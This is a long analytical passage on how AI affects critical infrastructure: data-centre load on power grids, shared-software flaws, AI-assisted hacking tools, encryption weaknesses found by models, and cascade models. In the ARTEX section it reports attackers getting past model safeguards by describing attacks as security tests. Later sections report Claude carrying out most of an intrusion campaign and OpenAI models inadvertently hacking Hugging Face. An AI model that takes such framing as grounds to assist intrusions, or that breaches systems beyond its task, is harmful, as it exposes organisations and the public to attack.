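Nobody has published AI's share of these losses. Dominion estimates that northern Virginia's two main clusters process 70% of the world's internet traffic, so a good deal of the load there is probably ordinary web and cloud computing. NERC's "computational load" category groups AI training with cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centres. PJM's forecast of 30 GW of growth also covers all kinds of data centres.

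Sudden disconnection is not unique to AI, as NERC has recorded similar incidents with cryptocurrency miners and with oil and gas sites. AI adds to the problem mainly by increasing electricity demand, and the IEA's projection is the best evidence of how large that increase is. AI training also has its own pattern of power use. Interviewed by Roberts (2026) in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, the energy modeller Doug Bryan explains that processors' power use rises and falls sharply as a training run moves through its stages. Engineers worry about these swings even when every site stays connected.

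### The NERC alert and the new rules

In September 2025 NERC sent grid companies a formal warning about large loads and asked what they knew about the ones already connected. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 25,504 MW of it, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance. Those sites might well stay connected, but planners have no sound way to estimate how much demand the next fault will remove.

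On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the highest of its three grades. According to Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, this level is reserved for actions essential to grid reliability. NERC issued the alert because engineers had seen sudden load losses and strong oscillations develop within seconds, too fast for people to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

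NERC's alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions. Planners should collect data on each site's protection settings, and review them again if the site changes use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Line owners should test new sites before they start operating, where possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%, and should install recorders to capture what happens in a fault. Control rooms should be able to contact the sites directly. Grid companies had to report back by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for declining to act. The alert went only to grid companies, because data centres were not yet subject to NERC's standards.

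Binding rules need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file changes that would bring computing sites under its authority by the end of the year, and to submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. In August, NERC (2026) released three draft standards for comment, covering the data that sites must supply for studies, communication during operations, and the coordination of protection settings. Walton (2026) reported in October that the rules would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026) reported that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

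NERC's first set of rules does not include a minimum *ride-through* standard, the requirement most directly relevant to the Virginia event. This standard would set how large a voltage or frequency disturbance a site must withstand, and for how long, before it may disconnect. NERC expects to add one in 2027. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* notes that a NERC working group has suggested using a rule Texas recently adopted as the baseline.

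PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) describes PJM's filing of 16 November, which aims to keep large computing sites connected during faults on the transmission system. An earlier version, PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), would have applied the rule to existing sites if a modification took them to 50 MW or more. Sites that were already connected caused the July loss, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how FERC treats older data centres.

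### Data centres as a help to the grid

The Data Center Coalition, the developers' trade group, replied to NERC's alert that NERC should recognise the essential role of data centres, consider what their equipment can and can't do, and avoid singling out one industry. The last point has some merit because oil and gas sites have also dropped off grids. But none of the recent losses of load in Virginia came from an oilfield, and NERC's argument is based on how power electronics behave during a fault, regardless of who owns them.

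The coalition also argues that data centres benefit the grid by encouraging investment in new generation. For example, Microsoft's demand for steady power led to the reopening of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. So far, however, new supply in PJM's region has not kept up. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* describes a plan under which the largest new sites would have to provide their own new capacity, get it through a special PJM procurement, or face cuts when power is short. PJM also wants to study power stations and large electricity users together, which would let states and utilities bill data-centre companies directly for the grid upgrades they cause. The coalition objects that the combined process could lengthen delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*.

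The generators that caused trouble on 22 July could also relieve a shortage. Twenty days earlier, when PJM's demand appears to have set an all-time record, the operator warned large customers in parts of Maryland and Virginia that it might tell them to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. According to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body, PJM never gave the order. The difference between the two cases is advance notice. If operators know that 3,800 MW of demand will leave the grid, they can reduce generation to match. In a shortage, the drop would help, as it equals more than half of the gap in PJM's last auction. Running diesel generators more often would expose neighbours to more exhaust.

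Regulators are trying to make such help routine. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) summarises the proposals that six regional grid operators filed after FERC orders in June. The subjects FERC raised included flexible service for customers who can cut their demand on request.

Kalra and colleagues doubt that AI companies will find this attractive. AI sites need constant, intense power, and computing is so valuable to their owners that a higher electricity price may not persuade them to slow down. Batteries could solve this problem by letting a site run for a few hours without drawing power from the grid or idling its processors. Roberts and the advisers he interviewed discuss how batteries and software updates could eventually make data centres a tool for grid stability. They don't present this as imminent, and their firm advises utilities and technology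 companies, so it may have a commercial interest in the idea. Still, the obstacles look more commercial than technical, because sites already own equipment that can take them off the grid in a fraction of a second.

### Power supply as a matter between states

Kalra and colleagues argue that access to enough electricity will influence where companies build advanced AI and who owns and controls it. They worry that American forecasts rely on market data, while China and the Gulf states can ignore the market. For example, a Chinese ministry can order a power line before there are customers for it, whereas American utilities publish long-term plans that weigh expected demand against cost and other goals.

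China has built long-distance power lines much faster than the United States. Chinese state companies built a 1,287-mile high-voltage line from dams in Sichuan to the eastern province of Jiangsu in under three years. The TransWest Express, a 732-mile line that will carry wind power from Wyoming to the American Southwest, took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking in 2023. In 2022 China also began a programme to move computing from its crowded east coast to western provinces with more land and energy. By mid-2024 the state had invested more than $6.1 billion in eight national computing clusters.

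The Gulf states can offer foreign companies money and energy. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chair is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Kalra and colleagues think that countries with ample electricity could persuade American companies to move AI training and research abroad. The host government would then have some control over the sites, so a shortage of transformers or permits in Virginia can become a diplomatic concern.

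The RAND comparison is suggestive, but it comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Kalra and colleagues chose projects with good English-language documentation and a visible tie to national strategy, which may favour successes. One of their examples is Neom, the Saudi desert city that the state has kept funding even while scaling back parts of the plan. China's electricity supply has often been unreliable, and its grid has wasted renewable power it could not carry. Official figures in these countries may also overstate what exists, because local officials benefit from reporting progress.

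More efficient models could make leadership in AI depend less on electricity, though people may use more computing as it gets cheaper. Kalra and colleagues suggest that American strength may lie in such innovation, and in planning that weighs reliability and fairness to other customers as well as speed. Others want the US government to take more direct control of power projects, as its rivals do. That would bring the political drawbacks of securitisation that Wæver described.

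## Shared software: one weakness in many sectors

Data centres in Virginia switched to backup power together because they were on the same grid and had similar protection settings. Software can link organisations that have no physical connection. Water companies, banks, supermarkets and armed forces buy the same industrial controllers, rent the same cloud services and build on the same *libraries* (collections of ready-made code). They also rely on the same encryption and, increasingly, the same AI models. A flaw in any of these is a common cause because it exposes every user at once.

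### Rarer failures, but larger ones

The danger is older than today's AI. In 2017 the WannaCry virus, linked to North Korea, infected hospitals, banks and factories in more than 150 countries. A month later NotPetya, malware linked to Russia, struck Ukraine's financial and energy systems, then spread abroad and did about $10 billion of damage. *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a summary of a *Financial Times* analysis in the Romanian newspaper *Adevărul*, describes both cases.

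A shared program can also fail without being attacked. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. Bloomberg's *US Federal Agencies Hit in Outage Caused by CrowdStrike Glitch* (2024) reported trouble at the FBI, the Justice Department and the Treasury, while the Defense Department said its operations were unaffected.

Like other common causes of failure, shared software can leave the average number of failures unchanged. Suppose ten utilities each have a 2% chance of a serious software failure in a year. If they run unrelated programs, there is an 18% chance that at least one fails and almost no chance that all ten do. If they all run one program and any failure hits every user, there is a 2% chance that all ten fail and a 98% chance that none do. The average is 0.2 failures a year in both cases. Utilities that lend each other staff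 and equipment in an emergency would still be worse off sharing software, because no neighbour could help when it failed.

Attackers can change the 2%, however. They pay c once to find a flaw and can then use it against n targets worth v each, so the search is profitable if nv is greater than c. This is why popular software attracts attacks. If AI cuts c from $100,000 to $1,000 and each target is worth $500, the search becomes profitable with more than 2 targets instead of more than 200. Defenders can search more cheaply too, but every owner has to install the repair, and some don't know they have the program.

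### The warning about industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026 five American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, DOE and EPA, warned that hackers were using AI-written scripts to probe one family of Siemens industrial controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the most targeted sectors. Arms manufacturers use the same controllers. A flaw shared by a food warehouse and an electricity company is therefore now a real threat as well as a test case.

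The agencies thought the hackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The activity had not led to any confirmed destructive attack, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. AI reduced the skill and time that hackers needed. The weaknesses were familiar ones, such as outdated software, poor passwords and controllers left reachable from the internet.

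The warning followed at least 30 incidents at water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. Cybersecurity experts suspected Iran, but federal officials had not formally blamed it, and President Trump said he did not believe it was involved, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* attributes a rise in attacks on infrastructure to the American war with Iran. If that is right, the war is affecting town water supplies through equipment that thousands of unrelated owners bought for convenience.

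### Freezers in several countries

Hackers raised the temperature in French supermarket freezers and cold rooms overnight in October 2026, in some places to 50°C. They hit about 350 to 700 stores. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports that the head of the Intermarché chain told local television that losses would probably exceed tens of millions of euros. A second wave in early November reached at least nine European countries, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets*.

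Rival chains failed together because they often buy from the same supplier, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. Many of the controllers came from the Danish company Danfoss. Two months before the French attack, a security firm had reported flaws in one Danfoss system. Danfoss had issued a fix, but it apparently did not cover older versions the company no longer supported. Shoppers who find one supermarket empty normally go to a competitor, but they can rely on this less when both stores use the same controllers.

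The same kind of equipment serves other sectors. The Pentagon is treating August freezer failures at shops on American military bases as suspected cyberattacks, although investigators have not publicly connected them with the European ones, according to Khaleej Times' *Hackers target supermarket freezers as Europe moves to prevent further attacks* (2026). Officials have confirmed no attack on medical refrigeration. The security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries, according to Cybernews' *Who’s behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*.

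The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI was involved. It also reports a British warning that the French fridges were online with default passwords, which attackers can use without a frontier model. The attacks are strong evidence that shared equipment can spread harm across borders, but they don't show that AI makes this worse.

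### ARTEX and the models behind it

AI's role is much clearer in the FBI's notice of 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to break into computer networks. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. Their targets included finance, energy, health care, telecommunications and defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

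ARTEX relies on outside AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. On the attackers' systems that the FBI examined, cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common, partly because they showed no visible safeguards when users described an attack as a security test. Stricter rules at one AI company may therefore just send attackers to another. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that copies of ARTEX still circulate although the developer withdrew it on 8 October, and that researchers found more than 1,600 of its control consoles exposed online in early November.

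In one campaign, attackers compromised a backup service from the software company ConnectWise and used it to try to enter the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives the number of confirmed compromises as at least 162, or about 7%, although some reports describe all the accounts as breached. The shared supplier exposed all the customers, but their own defences may have protected most of them.

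The FBI also said that attackers gained high-level access in less than three hours in some intrusions. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports that this was the fastest case, not the average, and that the South Korean financial firms breached with ARTEX lacked basic protections. Google's researchers find such tools fairly easy to detect so far but expect this to change.

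Ordinary users of AI also depend on a small number of models. Kolt and colleagues point out that one attack can work on several similar models, so a hospital and a bank with no connection to each other could be vulnerable to the same attack. Buying from two AI companies offers some protection, but the companies may share suppliers. A Microsoft outage in November disrupted email and office services at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Variety can also be dangerous. In one of Darius and colleagues' electricity-market scenarios, different kinds of AI agents make the market chaotic by reacting to one another.

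### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos after finding the model so good at discovering security flaws that it needed extra safeguards. The company says Mythos could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it was tried on. The flawed software included several major libraries that other programs use for encryption, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*.

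A restriction like this can give defenders a head start, because if trusted users find a flaw in a shared library first, its maintainers can prepare a fix before attackers know where to look. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a similar step in September, when it limited the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

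Limits on access also keep good tools from many defenders. A *Washington Post* commentary, as summarised by the Greek site Enikos, opposes limits for this reason and argues that competition already gives security companies strong incentives to find flaws. Limits also fail if someone steals the model. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 meeting of 50 experts said many AI laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or start-up than to that of an organisation guarding national secrets. The best argument for limits is that they can gain some months, provided that software owners use the time to fix flaws.

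In August American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. A few people with good models can find such flaws, but the fixes have to be installed on a vast number of servers.

### Hurried repairs and the November outages

A *patch* is a change to a program that removes a flaw. It can also break other systems that depend on the old behaviour, so careful organisations test it first. While they test, attackers can exploit the flaw.

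Faster discovery could cause more outages even if nobody is careless. Suppose, for illustration, that an untested patch has a 10% chance of causing an outage, and each day of testing halves that chance. Each day also brings a 0.1% chance that attackers get in first, and a break-in does ten times as much damage as an outage. Testing for three days minimizes the expected damage and leaves a 1.25% chance of an outage. If AI makes attackers four times as likely to get in on any given day, the best testing time falls to one day, which leaves a 5% chance of an outage. If AI also doubles the number of patches, the expected number of outages is eight times as high.

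American officials suspected that something like this happened in November 2026, when several large organisations had failures within a week. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) and Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) give the explanations public at the time.

| Organisation | What failed | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
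| Microsoft, 12 November | Email and other office services, for about a day | An earlier network upgrade, "not related to cyber or AI" |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Flights across the United States, for four and a half hours | Too much data from routers in two states; underlying cause unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Some banking services | A software bug |
| Apple, 17 November | Services including iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
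| NSA, 17 November | An internal communications network | Routine maintenance, according to the agency; patches, according to the intelligence director |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to patches for a PHP flaw that researchers had found with AI. He added that systems were not always restarting as expected after upgrades, or handing work to one another properly. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also suspected that patches had caused the outage. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, gave the same explanation for the other disruptions. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents completely unrelated.

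Only the NSA outage has a public link to AI, and the agency's description of it was blander than Clayton's. The failures at Microsoft and Apple, like the NSA's, followed changes the organisations made to their own systems, but such changes caused outages long before AI could find flaws. Cuts in technical staff are another possible common cause. The US government's main cyber security agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump's second term began. Chance may also explain part of the cluster, because reporters look harder for a second outage after a dramatic first one. Warner's mechanism is plausible, but the evidence supports it for only one of the five outages.

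### Encryption

Encryption is the clearest case of a shared weakness because a flaw can lie in the algorithm, the mathematical method that the software follows. Programmers can fix an error in an encryption library by correcting the code, but a weak algorithm weakens every program that uses it, even if the code is correct and whichever company wrote it. The same encryption protects militaries, banks, governments and private individuals (Ars Technica, *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*, 2026).

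In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a *digital signature* scheme (a method for proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers, future machines that could break many of today's methods. Experts had reviewed it for two years. The model worked with one researcher, who did not specialise in this kind of encryption, and needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. For the smallest version of HAWK, the work of recovering a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and would lose much of its appeal.

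Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did the public no harm and may have prevented a bad standard. Anthropic also reported an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, when it is weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The full cipher is unaffected.

Checking such results can take longer than producing them. Mythos devised the AES attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was right. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running it, whereas experts must check subtler improvements even if a computer has checked the proof. A government may therefore have to act on a report of a serious weakness before it knows how serious the weakness is.

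That problem became more pressing on 2 December, when the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. It said these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other government bodies added that the threat was not yet immediate or widespread, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery.

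*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to confine such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the statement as a sign that the tests were continuing.

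A pause in research would limit how many people know about the weaknesses, making a leak less likely while everyone else changes their encryption. The benefit depends on how soon a rival could find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too, although it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same ones. Restricting the results while research continues, as the companies say they are doing, keeps some of the benefit of a pause without relying on rivals to wait.

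The statement says the weaknesses do not affect the American government's new *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A June order gave the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to change how they exchange keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. Switching cannot protect messages that adversaries have already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, so a weakness that someone learns to exploit in 2030 could expose military plans or medical records from 2026.

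Replacing encryption everywhere also amounts to a very large software patch. ExecutiveGov reports that the FAA wants to convert air traffic control to new encryption but faces old equipment and compatibility problems. The FAA blamed instability in old equipment for November's halt to flights. The new encryption standards will also be shared, and HAWK shows that expert review can miss a weakness. One precaution, which the FAA is also seeking, is to build systems whose owners can swap one algorithm for another without replacing everything else.

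### How much of the increase is due to AI

Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. The number of active groups rose from 33 to 114 over the same period. In the first nine months of 2026, the company counted about 7,500 cases. Its researchers found that not all of these involved AI, and that none of the incidents they analysed was fully automated.

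The timing suggests a modest role for AI so far. From 2020 to 2025 the count grew by an average of 36% a year. If cases continue at the rate seen so far in 2026, the year's total will be about 10,000, which is 41% more than in 2025. The earlier trend would have produced about 9,700. The comparison is rough because attackers already had AI tools in the later years of that trend and the count includes only one kind of crime. The insurance broker Marsh reported a sharper rise among its clients, from 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May to 105 in the last two weeks of October 2026, but two fortnights are a small sample and the figures don't separate out AI.

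Attacks with little human involvement are possible. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, which Anthropic disrupted, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither case contradicts Orange's finding, which concerns the extortion cases it analysed.

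Criminals have little reason to automate everything while simpler methods are profitable. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop WannaCry, says that most attackers won't spend money on finding new flaws when a deceptive email gets them in for free. This could change as the cost of finding flaws falls. Hutchins says major powers such as China, Russia and the United States are an exception because they build up tools for future operations. Outsiders see only the tools these states have used, so crime figures are a poor guide to what the states could do to a power grid or a water system.

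## Cascades: how a power failure spreads to other sectors

All sixteen sectors that the United States treats as critical infrastructure rely on electricity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A blackout therefore affects telephones, banks and hospitals whether a storm, a badly tightened bolt or a hacker caused it. How far the failure spreads depends on how long other sectors can operate without the grid, and on whether their own failures then make the blackout worse. Physicists began to model this feedback around 2009. Their early results were alarming, but engineers have since disputed how well those results describe real power grids.

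### Two networks that need each other

The best-known model comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010. It represents a power grid and a communications network as two sets of points, or *nodes*, with links running at random between the nodes of each set. Every power station needs control signals from one particular computer, and that computer needs electricity from the same power station. A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to its network's core, the one large group of nodes that are still joined together. A cascade then runs as follows:

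1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. The loss breaks up the grid. Power stations outside its core stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The communications network now has gaps. Its links follow different routes from the grid's, so a different set of nodes loses contact with the core. These computers fail and take their power stations with them.
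4. The grid breaks up further, and failures pass back and forth until both networks share one stable core or have none.

The mathematics is short. Let k be the average number of links per node and x the fraction of nodes that remain. In a random network, the fraction g of those remaining nodes that belong to the core satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−kxg)

A core exists only if kx is greater than 1, so a single network with four links per node falls apart after losing 75% of its nodes. In the coupled pair, each network also loses the nodes that depend on failed nodes in the other. If a fraction p of the nodes survives the first failures, the cascade stops where x = p·g(x). That equation has a solution above zero only if kp is at least 2.4554. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, but its equations give 2.4554.) With four links per node, p must be at least 0.614, so the pair falls apart after losing about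 38.6% of its nodes.

The collapse is also abrupt. With an average of four links per node, the pair's shared core still holds 31% of all nodes at the threshold, and slightly more damage destroys all of it. A single network's core shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage grows.

| Steps completed | Core if 35% of nodes fail at first | Core if 40% fail at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 52.7% |
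| 2 | 51.2% | 43.4% |
| 4 | 47.2% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 46.1% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 46.0% | 22.1% |
| 15 | 46.0% | 0% |

A single network that lost 40% of its nodes would keep the 52.7% shown in the first row. The coupled pair loses nine more percentage points at the second step but only about one and a half at the eighth, when an operator might reasonably think the worst was over. The losses then grow again, and nothing remains after the fifteenth step.

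Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many links, lose their protective effect when two networks depend on each other. Hubs protect a single network because random failures seldom hit them. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. And if two networks have the same average number of links per node, the one with more hubs also has more nodes with very few links, which are easy to cut off.

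### Partial coupling

The model assumes that every node needs a partner. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) relaxes this assumption by letting only some of the nodes depend on the other network. The collapse is still abrupt when coupling is strong, but it becomes gradual when coupling is weak enough, although failures still pass back and forth.

If every communications node needs the grid, and both networks have the same, fairly high, average number of links, the collapse is gradual when fewer than about 21% of the grid's nodes need communications in return. At that threshold, with an average of four links per node, the communications network survives until the grid has lost about 54% of its nodes at random, compared with 39% when every grid node needs communications. Utilities can make a sudden collapse less likely by keeping staff who can run a substation by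 hand, and phone companies can do so by putting batteries at their masts.

Geography weakens this reassurance. Power lines have to cross land, so grids resemble lattices, in which each node connects only to its nearest neighbours, more than they resemble random networks. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports that any coupling between two square lattices makes the collapse abrupt. A single lattice falls apart after losing about 41% of its nodes, and a fully coupled pair after about 17%.

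Coupling can also relieve a network. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models networks that pass excess load to one another, as neighbouring grids do. A few interconnections cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Too many interconnections created more paths for cascades to spread in from the other network. PJM benefited from load sharing in July 2026, when its surplus power flowed into neighbouring grids.

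### A control network that stops the cascade

None of these models includes the benefits of the communications network. In practice, operators connect a grid to a control network to see an overload and act before it spreads. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) includes this function in its simulations.

They started with a model of the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, and calculated how electricity flows through it. In this model, a failed line's current can overload another line hundreds of miles away, whereas in the abstract models failure usually moves to a neighbour or a partner. They also added a communications network that mostly followed the same routes as the power lines. A control centre could cut demand or generation wherever it still had a connection, choosing the smallest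 cuts that would relieve the overloaded lines.

They removed 5% of the nodes at random, repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, and counted how often the grid still served at least half of its demand. The results depended on what happened when one network failed:

- If communications always kept working, more coupling made the grid more robust.
- If a communications node became likelier to fail as its local area lost power, more coupling still helped, though less. This was the researchers' middle case, in which batteries work but can run out.
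- If the failure of a communications node immediately shut down the generators and customers at the same place, more coupling made the grid more fragile.

Korkali and colleagues call the last case unrealistic. Grid control systems generally run on their own networks, separate from the public internet, and most of their nodes have batteries. A substation that loses contact normally keeps running under local control. Communications failures after Italy's 2003 blackout slowed restoration but did not widen the blackout.

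The Polish grid has about 2.42 links per node, which suggests another reason to doubt the earlier model. A random network fully coupled to another in the way Buldyrev and colleagues describe needs 2.4554 links per node to have a shared core, so one as sparse as the Polish grid would have none even before anything failed. Real grids hold together partly because their control networks follow similar routes and don't depend on the grid node for node.

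The Polish result is limited because the simulated control centre receives true measurements and always picks the best response. An attacker inside the centre could use the same connections to spread a bad command, which the study did not test. The result therefore supports more coupling only where the utility can keep control of the centre.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the power grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Investigators from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to rising voltage. Power stations disconnected to avoid damage, which removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more stations disconnected. The final sequence took less than half a minute, including five seconds in which Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, roughly 60% of what the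 country was using.

Electric trains, metros, traffic lights and many card terminals stopped almost at once. Rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains in Spain. Hospitals switched to generators, kept urgent care going and postponed routine work. Mobile networks failed more slowly. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, measured Spanish internet use about 60% below the previous week's level just after the collapse and about 80% below it within five hours. In Portugal the drop grew from about 50% to about 90%. The first drop probably came from home and office equipment losing power, and the later one partly from phone masts running out of battery.

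Operators restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power and the power lines to France and Morocco. Portugal restored its transmission grid shortly after midnight, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain did so at about four in the morning, about 15 hours after the collapse. Rail services took longer to recover because trains and crews were in the wrong places.

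AI played no known part in the blackout, and the Spanish government's inquiry found no sign of a cyberattack. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, says there is no public case of an AI agent giving destructive commands to a grid.

The failure also did not follow Buldyrev's model. It spread from the grid to the phones, but the grid had collapsed before the phones could affect it. This matches the short one-way paths that van Eeten and colleagues found in news reports, although the disruption was far larger than in most of their incidents. False explanations circulated, but the streets stayed largely calm. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several earlier blackouts and found no significant civil unrest, which counts against the common assumption that a long power cut soon brings disorder. We can infer little from this about a blackout lasting a week, when hospitals would need fuel deliveries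 and shops would run out of food.

### The $100 billion blackout

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, works out how severe an attack would have to be to cause a loss of $100 billion. The attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. This does not mean that such an attack is likely, though news reports have treated the finding as a forecast.

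No cyberattack on record has come close to causing a blackout as large as the one GovAI describes. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers, and engineers restored it in about six hours, according to the Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Ukraine Power Grid Attack (2015)*. That is about 1.4 million customer-hours. GovAI's blackout would come to 16.8 billion person-hours, which is consistent with its claim that the disruption would be four orders of magnitude greater than that of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The Iberian blackout was an accident and much larger than the Ukrainian one. If 55 million people lost power for an average of ten hours, it reached about 3% of GovAI's total.

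GovAI's $100 billion loss figure is uncertain. It works out at about $143 per person per day. A 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge described hackers disabling 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The attack left 93 million people without power (Insurance Journal) for about four days and cost $243 billion, including knock-on losses (Fortune, 2015). That is about $650 per person per day, more than four times GovAI's rate. At the Lloyd's rate, GovAI's blackout would cost about $460 billion and would reach $100 billion in a day and a half. The comparison is rough because losses don't rise evenly with each day, but it shows that the method of counting losses can decide whether an attack crosses a $100 billion line.

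GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or setting off a cascading failure and keeping the grid from recovering. It found that the main obstacle for attackers is organisational rather than any single technical step, since they would have to combine many kinds of skill and hit dozens to hundreds of targets.

This obstacle also helps explain why a regional attack is more likely than a national one, a view that Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?* quotes from a news account of GovAI's work. The mainland United States has three largely separate grids, as CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* notes, so a cascade in one does not automatically spread to the others. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers must disable 20 targets to bring down one grid and have a 90% chance of disabling each one. If the attempts are independent,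 the attackers have about a 12% chance of bringing down one chosen grid and about a 0.2% chance of bringing down all three. If AI raised their success rate at each target to 99%, those chances would be about 82% and 55%. AI that made attackers only slightly more reliable could therefore make a national attack much more likely relative to a regional one.

Attackers may not need to disable every target, however. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in the Lloyd's scenario, disabling 10% of the targeted generators was enough. If many substations use the same controllers, an attack that works at one may also be more likely to work at others.

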